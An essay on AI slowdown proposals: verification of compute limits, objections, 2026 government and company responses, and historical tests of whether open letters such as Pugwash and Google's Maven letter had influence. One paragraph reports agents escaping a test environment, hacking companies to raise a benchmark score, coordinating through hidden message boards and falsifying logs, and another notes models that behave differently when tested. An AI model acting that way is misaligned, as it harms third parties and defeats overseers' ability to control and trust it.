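1. Each state declares its large data centres and the chips in them.
2. Inspectors compare the declarations with factory output, sales records, electricity use and satellite images, and visit some of the sites.
3. Operators keep tamper-resistant logs of large training runs. Inspectors pick a small part of a run, repeat the computation on equipment that both sides trust, and see whether the result matches the log.
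4. Outside evaluators test the models and look at how the company uses them internally.

The first two steps rely mostly on methods arms control inspectors already know. The third has never worked between hostile states and would require them to trust the same equipment. An inspector who can check a training run may also learn how to copy it, so each side would have to prove what its computers did without revealing the model.

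Better training methods would also weaken any limit over time. Suppose states cap the computing power used to train a model, and better methods halve the amount needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a developer could reach the same ability with an eighth of the computing power, so governments would have to keep lowering the cap. Eventually the cap would restrict many ordinary users of computing.

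Limits on automated research would be even harder to verify. The chips that serve customers can also run AI agents that write code and test ideas for the next model, and counting chips won't show which they are doing. To police the "automated AI development" that the employees' letter describes, or the fully automated self-improvement in the Rome Declaration, inspectors would need access to companies' internal work, and probably protected ways for staff to report violations.

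Politics is making the first two steps harder. China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it is developing its own competing chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The United States could use Nvidia's sales to estimate how many of its chips China had, but for Chinese chips it would have to depend on Beijing's records or on spying. No one declares smuggled chips, and Mint reports that US authorities were investigating possible smuggling.

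Outside evaluators could start soonest, since they need no treaty. According to Sputnik, Scott Bessent expects Washington and Beijing to compare methods for testing models "before their release". But that is late in the process, because a company can use an unreleased model for months to develop the next one. Evaluators would therefore need access during training, and they would have to allow for models that behave differently when tested.

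Imperfect verification can still be useful. Suppose a state thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is restraining itself, and inspections would catch 80% of secret racing without raising false alarms. After a clean inspection, the state should be about 77% sure that its rival is restraining itself. In the game, this is enough for restraint when *p* is 0.15, but not when it is 0.12. A state that valued restraining itself while its rival raced at −8 would need inspections that caught about 96% of secret racing, and nobody knows how to inspect software that reliably.

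### Four objections

One objection to a slowdown is that rivals will not stop. President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins", and many people at US companies and in Congress fear that slowing down would hand the lead to China. Officials in Beijing suspect that a slowdown would favor the United States. At the first formal talks on AI, in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation soon turned to American export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time of the talks, told the newspaper that Chinese officials "naturally" see any American proposal for limits as a trap.

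The usual reply is that recent appeals ask for a coordinated slowdown, and the employees concede in their letter that no company or country can easily stop alone. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed, thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with. This answers the charge of naivety but doesn't show that the two countries would agree. Amodei, for example, wants to cooperate with China on the pace of AI while still limiting its access to advanced chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States restricts China's computing power at the same time.

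In the game, if a slowdown would keep China in second place, mutual restraint might be worth only 2 to Beijing instead of 3. With *p* at 0.15, China would then do better by racing, whatever the United States did, even with perfect verification. The United States, expecting this, would race too. A slowdown that offers nothing to the country that is behind will probably fail. The Rome Declaration at least recognises this problem. Its preamble says that the concentration of AI in a few countries leaves "limited incentives for cooperation", and its first principle calls for ways to share the benefits.

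LeCun is the best-known researcher who considers the risks speculative. In Switzerland the Chinese delegation also dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical. Since then there has been more evidence of the risks. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios. More than 1,200 agents communicated through hidden message boards, and nearly 700 of them penetrated Hugging Face and falsified logs to conceal it, according to dpa-AFX and VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

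The incident shows that companies don't always control the systems they test. But breaking into a software company falls far short of ending civilisation, and we can't judge from the incident how likely that is. LeCun can reasonably say that engineers should respond with better containment, as they would after an industrial accident. People who want a slowdown can reply that containment failed at one of the richest and best-staffed companies in the field, and that the next models will be more capable. The incident supports outside inspection and compulsory reporting more strongly than it supports a ban on superintelligence.

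**Present harms get neglected.** Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell made this objection in 2023, days after the pause letter cited their paper on the dangers of language models. They argued that talk of future catastrophe distracts from what companies are already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without consent and concentrating power.

Audits, liability and incident reports would help people harmed by today's systems as well as guard against later dangers. Newer appeals also mention present or near-term harms, at least briefly. The Global Call for AI Red Lines warns of mass unemployment, and the Rome Declaration asks that developers be liable for how their models behave. But a pause in training does nothing for someone whom an existing program has wrongly refused a loan, and legislators who work on a pause have less time for such problems.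 Present harms are therefore a good reason to ask for more than a slowdown, but not a reason to reject one.

**Restraint protects the leading firms.** LeCun and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, argued in 2023 that large companies were exaggerating the danger to win rules that would hurt open-source competitors. Supporters of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, published their own letter in July 2026. Willison points out that Anthropic did not sign it. The company replied that it had never advocated banning such models, though Amodei called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs). China's Commerce Ministry calls distillation common practice and accuses the United States of seeking a monopoly.

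The objection is convincing when the leading companies would set the pace themselves. If four competitors agreed to release models more slowly, each would keep its customers and spend less on the next model, much like members of a cartel. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, acknowledged that coordination raises antitrust problems. The objection is less convincing against a public limit on the largest training runs, which would restrict the leaders first and not affect small firms. But even a public limit would make it harder for a newcomer to overtake the leaders, and open-weight models are a difficulty because nobody can recall them after release. Governments would at least have to set the limit and publish their reasons for it.

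### How companies and governments responded in 2026

The companies changed their position most. On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to ask explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. OpenAI helped shape the wording of *Pacing the Frontier* in July and endorsed it, as did Anthropic. Sam Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers slowed down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day.

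These endorsements are surprising given the money involved. Axios estimates that about 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. But endorsing a slower pace is much easier than keeping to one. The companies' main argument is that they cannot slow down alone, which also gives each of them a reason to continue until the others stop.

The Trump administration moved part of the way toward these appeals. In May it was quietly exploring an emergency channel with Beijing, because the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems had alarmed both governments. But on 13 September Trump played down calls for government to slow AI. In November, at a summit in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, as quoted by VOA. That position rules out most of what the Global Call for AI Red Lines proposes.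 It is also in tension with his statement, reported by Mint, that both he and Xi Jinping want regulations. Some members of Congress would go much further than the administration. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

Beijing rejected Amodei's essay and presented itself as the more cooperative side. A foreign ministry spokesperson said on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook. However, China's minister of state security had recently asked for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he proposed that the two countries work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese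 state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has offered to limit the pace of its own development. In the week of that meeting, the United States moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced AI chips remotely.

The dialogue and incident channel that the two governments announced in September are more modest. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House promised the talks would meet by November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report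 serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. He thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks relations may not now allow much more than this, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

At home, the Trump administration relies on a voluntary accord with six companies: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January date. None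 of these steps limits how fast the companies may develop AI. An auditor hired and paid by a company would also do little to reassure Beijing unless Chinese experts could see and test the results.

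## Finding out whether a letter changed anything

Six weeks after *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development. They might well have done so without the employees' letter, since Anthropic had already asked for a coordinated pause in June and OpenAI had learned in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

### A test in five steps

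Anyone who claims that a letter had influence should be able to do the following:

1. Name the decision that changed, who made it and when. "Raised awareness" is too vague to check.
2. Show that the decision-maker knew the text, for example from minutes, a memoir or an official reply.
3. Check the timing. If officials were already planning the decision before the letter appeared, the letter can at most have hurried or adjusted it.
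4. Consider what else could explain the change, such as cost, an election, a scandal or a rival's move.
5. Compare the letter with a similar one that failed.

A change that soon follows a letter is weak evidence that the letter caused it, because many things happen after any letter. An official who quotes the text is better evidence, although officials also quote famous people to support decisions they have already made. Comparing successful letters with failed ones can also be informative, but people rarely do it because nobody keeps a list of the failures. The Mainau Declaration of 1955 came out six days after the Russell–Einstein Manifesto and attracted more laureates, but it produced no organisation like Pugwash. This suggests that a donor and an existing plan for a meeting did more for Pugwash than famous signatures did.

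The chance that a letter changed a company's decision depends on how often companies make the same decision without one. Suppose that companies criticized over a contract drop it in 20% of cases when staff write no letter and in 60% when they do. If staff wrote and the company dropped the contract, the chance that the letter changed the outcome is two in three, because 20 of every 60 such companies would have dropped it anyway. If the first figure were 50%, the chance would be only one in six. Both results assume that a letter never makes a company keep a contract it would otherwise have dropped. Nobody has these figures for real letters, but a reader can still ask what would probably have happened without one.

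Even without changing a decision, a letter can change officials' agenda, if they start to discuss or vote on something they had ignored, or their vocabulary, if they adopt its words. The 2015 letter on autonomous weapons probably helped keep the subject on the UN's agenda, but governments had begun talks there the year before. About 160 states now vote for UN resolutions on the subject, though there is still no treaty.

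A letter's effect on vocabulary is the easiest to find and also the easiest to overrate. Dylan Spaulding of the Union of Concerned Scientists (2025) writes that the Russell–Einstein Manifesto's call for "new thinking" strongly influenced Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union. Gorbachev did use that phrase, but he also had a failing economy to repair, and the shared wording doesn't show that he would have acted differently without the manifesto.

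### Pugwash and the treaties of 1963 and 1972

Historians have studied Pugwash for much longer than any recent letter, and some have used Soviet archives. Pugwash worked mainly through private meetings, so its record shows what can follow a declaration rather than what a declaration can do alone.

For *Unarmed forces*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista (1999) drew on Russian archives and interviews with Russian and Western activists. His finds included a 1972 report by Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group. According to Evangelista's *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023), Millionshchikov credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the 1963 test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1972 treaty on missile defence.

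This insider's report is weaker evidence than it looks. Its author wanted the government to keep supporting Pugwash, as Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) point out in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, so he had a reason to exaggerate. Evangelista also quotes a more modest and more believable account, in which people who knew the problems well could talk at Pugwash and then unofficially inform the government bodies that dealt with those problems.

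The test ban is the weaker of the two cases. In September 1962 American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference proposed sealed automatic stations that would record tremors to help detect underground nuclear tests. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept three of them on Soviet territory. His offer is the clearest sign of Pugwash's influence, because the timing fits and the proposal was specific enough to recognise. But the two governments never agreed on how many inspections to allow, and the treaty they signed in August 1963 did not require the stations because it left out underground tests.

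The treaty also had other causes, including public alarm about fallout and fear caused by the Cuban missile crisis. Pietrobon (2016), in *The role of Norman Cousins and Track II diplomacy*, connects the breakthrough with a different unofficial channel, in which Cousins, an American magazine editor, carried messages between Khrushchev and President John F. Kennedy.

Pugwash has a better claim to have influenced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited each side to two missile defence sites, later reduced to one. American scientists had concluded that such defences were dangerous because a country facing them would build more missiles to get through. In a crisis each side would also be tempted to strike first, because defences cope better with a weakened retaliation than with a full attack. Soviet scientists did not accept this reasoning at first, and Evangelista and colleagues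 say that the Americans worked hard to persuade them. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. Two Americans who met him before and after the change thought the meetings explained it.

Some of the Soviet scientists had access to the country's top leaders, so the meetings could have influenced the decision. But there is little evidence of what the scientists told the leaders. Interview notes in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* record that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope, and there is hardly any record of a scientist making the case against missile defences to a leader in person. The leaders also heard that case from American officials. In June 1967 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made it directly to the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin,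 who rejected it. By 1972 the Soviet leaders wanted an agreement with Washington for its own sake, and they may have decided that missile defences would not work anyway.

Evangelista thinks that none of these other reasons was enough. He may be right, but leaders who had given up on the technology would have lost little by signing it away, whatever their scientists thought. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, an online case study, argues more narrowly that Pugwash was not necessary for the outcome, but that if it had any effect, it was to lead Soviet negotiators to propose more extensive limits than they otherwise would have. I think that is about as much as the evidence supports.

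Historians also disagree about how much scientists' groups helped end the Cold War. Evangelista argued against a common belief that groups like Pugwash had negligible influence and that the Reagan administration alone ended it. *Unarmed Forces*, a review in Physics Today, calls his argument powerful. But Evangelista also lists other influences on cooperation between the two sides, including the rough equality of their arsenals, the cost of the arms race, Soviet memories of the Second World War and popular protest in the United States.

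Evangelista also thinks that respect for scientists gave Soviet scientists privileged access to their leaders, while American scientists had to compete with other groups. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov, for example, accompanied Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984 and became a close adviser. In August 1985 Gorbachev began a unilateral pause in nuclear testing, according to Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms*. The United States did not join it. Evangelista asks whether Chinese scientists have similar access today. He adds that contacts between Chinese and American scientists are now so common that meetings on arms control are less special than they were in 1957.

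Joseph Rotblat said in Peace Magazine's *The impact of Pugwash* that he could sometimes see the scientists educating each other, as on missile defence, but that at other times the effect showed only long afterwards. Such slow influence may be real, but it is hard to distinguish from no influence. Rubinson's *Pugwash literature review* (2019) lists the conferences' privacy among the obstacles to research. This privacy probably also let the participants speak freely.

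### Google and Project Maven

Employees' letters are easier to judge, because staff usually write to a named person about a decision that person is about to make. In spring 2018 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the company's work on Project Maven and adopt a policy against building warfare technology. More than 3,000 had signed by early April and about 4,000 signed in the end, nearly 5% of the staff of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The letter circulated inside the company, so false names were unlikely.

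Google's managers defended the contract at first, and several employees resigned. On 1 June the company told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. A week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

This is a strong case of a letter influencing a decision. The letter went to the person in charge, he changed course within two months, and nothing suggests that Google had planned to leave before its staff objected. Bad publicity and criticism from academics probably helped. It also helped that the contract was small, reportedly about $9 million at first. In February 2019, Microsoft employees asked their company to drop a contract worth up to $479 million to supply the US Army with combat headsets, and Microsoft refused.

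But the letter had little effect on the Pentagon. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work. Maven grew into the targeting system that American forces used against Iran. In February 2025, Google removed its pledge on weapons from its principles.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In early 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful use". Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In late February, while the two sides were still negotiating, employees of Google and OpenAI published "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences" and keep refusing those two uses. They argued that the Pentagon was telling each company that the others would give in. They said this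 tactic could work only if no company knew where the others stood, and they wrote the letter to provide that information.

Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* reports that on 26 February the letter had more than 160 signers from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* gives a later total of over 450, about half of them named. By 10 March there were nearly 900, according to Nolan's article, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* puts the number at almost 1,000. The organisers said they verified every signature but let people remain anonymous, so outsiders have to trust them about the unnamed half. More than 100 Google AI employees wrote separately to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits.

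The talks with Anthropic collapsed at the end of February. The Trump administration cancelled the company's government contracts and called it a "supply-chain risk", a label it had until then applied only to foreign companies. Anthropic filed two lawsuits. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, supported it in a court brief, arguing that punishing a leading American company would harm the whole industry. Anthropic was still challenging the label in early May. By September it had joined Trump's voluntary accord, which suggests that relations had improved, though the accord covers model safety, not military contracts.

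OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the collapse. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already told staff he was working on a contract with the limits Anthropic wanted, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*. The letter had only about 225 signers when that report appeared, so it probably does not explain his plan. Critics thought the deal conceded too much. Some customers boycotted ChatGPT, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned. Altman then apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. The letter may have contributed to the decision to renegotiate, but we can't separate its effect from the effects of the boycott and the resignation.

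### The April letter to Google

Google employees wrote again in April, after reports that the company might put its Gemini model on classified military networks. Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026) reports that more than 600 people had signed by 27 April, including over 18 senior staff. They wanted Google to refuse all classified work, disclose its existing military contracts and set up an ethics board that included employees. They asked for a complete refusal because nobody at Google could see how the military used a model on a classified network.

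Google signed the deal anyway. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that the letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May, and that Google said in a company memo that it "proudly" works with the military. The contract allows "any lawful purpose". It also says the military should not use Gemini for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to respect this. Google must also adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI thinks OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, gave at least some guarantee against domestic surveillance, though other parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine that guarantee.

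| | Maven letter, 2018 | "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | April letter, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Leave Maven; never build warfare technology | Refuse domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing | Refuse all classified work; disclose contracts; create an ethics board |
| Signers | More than 3,000 by early April; about 4,000 in the end | More than 200 on 26 February; nearly 900 by 10 March | More than 600 by 27 April; about 1,000 by early May |
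| Check on employment | Circulated inside Google | Organisers verified signatures; anonymity allowed | Not described by Quartz or Nolan |
| Company's response | Google defended the contract, then gave it up | OpenAI signed, apologised and promised to renegotiate | Google signed and defended the deal |
| Pentagon's response | Used other suppliers | Kept its demand for all lawful uses | Obtained the terms it wanted |
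| Outcome | Google left Maven | Possibly some effect at OpenAI; none visible at Google | The request failed |

The April letter and the Maven letter both asked Pichai to turn down military work, so the differences between them may explain why only one succeeded. The simplest difference is the share of staff who signed. Alphabet now has nearly 200,000 employees, so 1,000 signers are about 0.5% of the staff, compared with nearly 5% in 2018.

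A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened technology workers, and that companies hoped AI might even replace engineers. After the Maven protest, Google had also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. One DeepMind researcher said that some colleagues did not know about the April letter. The threat of replacement probably matters less to leading AI researchers, whom rival companies are eager to hire, but there are few of them.

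Refusing had also become riskier for a company. In 2018 Google lost only a contract, but in 2026 it had just seen the government blacklist Anthropic. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, but rivals were ready to replace Google in 2018 too, so competition alone cannot explain the difference. Google's leaders had also changed their minds about military work, since they dropped the weapons pledge more than a year before the April letter. Given these changes, even 4,000 signatures might not have been enough in 2026.

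### Who should set the limits?

According to Quartz, senior Pentagon officials say the military should be free to use commercial AI for any legal purpose. This gives them flexibility, and they say American law and military rules already set the limits. An officer in the middle of an operation also does not want to find that a supplier's model won't carry out a lawful order, or to ask a company's lawyers what a contract means.

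There is also a democratic argument that voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive or its engineers. Altman made a version of it when he said it was "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. Microsoft's chief executive had said much the same in 2019, when he refused to withhold technology from democratically elected institutions.

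The signers' best reply is that "lawful" permits a great deal. Legal experts told Nolan that the US government may legally buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which would amount to mass surveillance of Americans. No treaty bans autonomous weapons, so a contract that allows all lawful uses allows those too. The DeepMind researcher said that developers have not specifically trained or tested general-purpose models for such work. Gemini is too large and slow to run inside a drone, the researcher said, but the contract sets a precedent for later models that may be small and fast enough.

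The democratic argument is convincing against a company that wants to choose a government's policies, but much less so against one that declines to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, as the Pentagon did in 2018. It does not also need to label the supplier a security risk. But employees' letters are a poor substitute for legislation, because each company would set its own limits and managers could later remove them, as Google's did. Congress could write both of Anthropic's limits into law, which would answer the democratic objection and bind every supplier.

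### Has anyone taken up the Rome Declaration?

The Rome Declaration set no dates for its AI demands, unlike the Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose deadline is about to pass unmet. Anyone who wants to know whether the declaration had any influence should therefore decide in advance what would count as evidence.

| Later event | What would link it to the declaration | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
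| A state proposes a treaty on AI in nuclear command | It uses the words "reckless integration" or cites the assembly | The 2025 UN resolution on the same subject |
| A nuclear-armed state starts a fail-safe review | Officials say that the declaration prompted it | The Euro-Atlantic group's request in 2025 |
| A government or company requires a way to halt automated AI research | Its rules or records refer to the Rome clause | The Hugging Face breach; *Pacing the Frontier* |
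| A UN resolution mentions the declaration | The mention itself, though this shows an effect on the agenda at most | A delegation's wish to please the Vatican |
| A government says that humans must decide on nuclear launches | Very little, because most nuclear-armed states had already said so | Its own earlier policy |

*Pacing the Frontier* fails the test so far. Its timing and request fit, but nobody has shown that it drew on the declaration.

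As of early December 2026, there seems to be no press report of a state or international body citing the declaration. This is weak evidence that none has, because reporters ignore most UN speeches and working papers, and a delegate may have mentioned it in one of them.

The Holy See, which is a party to UN treaties and the declaration's host, has come closest. Its secretary of state, Cardinal Pietro Parolin, asked for limits on the pace of AI development at the UN on 24 September, according to Angelus News' *At UN, Vatican renews push for two-state peace, cautions on AI growth*. In October a Vatican diplomat criticised the integration of AI into nuclear weapons, according to the Catholic Culture headline *Vatican diplomat rues AI integration into nuclear weapons amid rising rhetoric*. A month later the Holy See asked the CCW's members for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons and a moratorium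 in the meantime, according to Daniel Payne's *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference*. The declaration is an unlikely source for that request, because none of its demands deals with autonomous weapons, although they appear in the longer title that Italian reports give it. Pope Leo's encyclical, which came out before the assembly met, is a more likely source for all three statements.

Shared wording needs the same care. The phrase "an unarmed and disarming peace" in the declaration's subtitle is Pope Leo's. At the signing, Rome's mayor said his city fully shared the commitment to such a peace, and he credited Leo, according to Key4biz's *AI, Dichiarazione di Roma. Ma qual è la strategia per investimenti?*. "Reckless integration" is a better phrase to search for, though translation can hide it. Valledaostaglocal.it's *Roma firma la pace del futuro* (2026) translated "reckless" into Italian as "irresponsabile",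 which most people would translate back as "irresponsible".

The meeting may also have influenced the people who attended it. Brian Schmidt, the physics laureate, told Clarke that bringing the groups together had "clarified the risk". Pugwash had its most plausible success this way, by changing the minds of a few scientists who could reach their leaders. To find out whether the Rome meeting did the same, a researcher could ask the AI company staff and government advisers who attended what they have done differently since, then check their answers with their colleagues.
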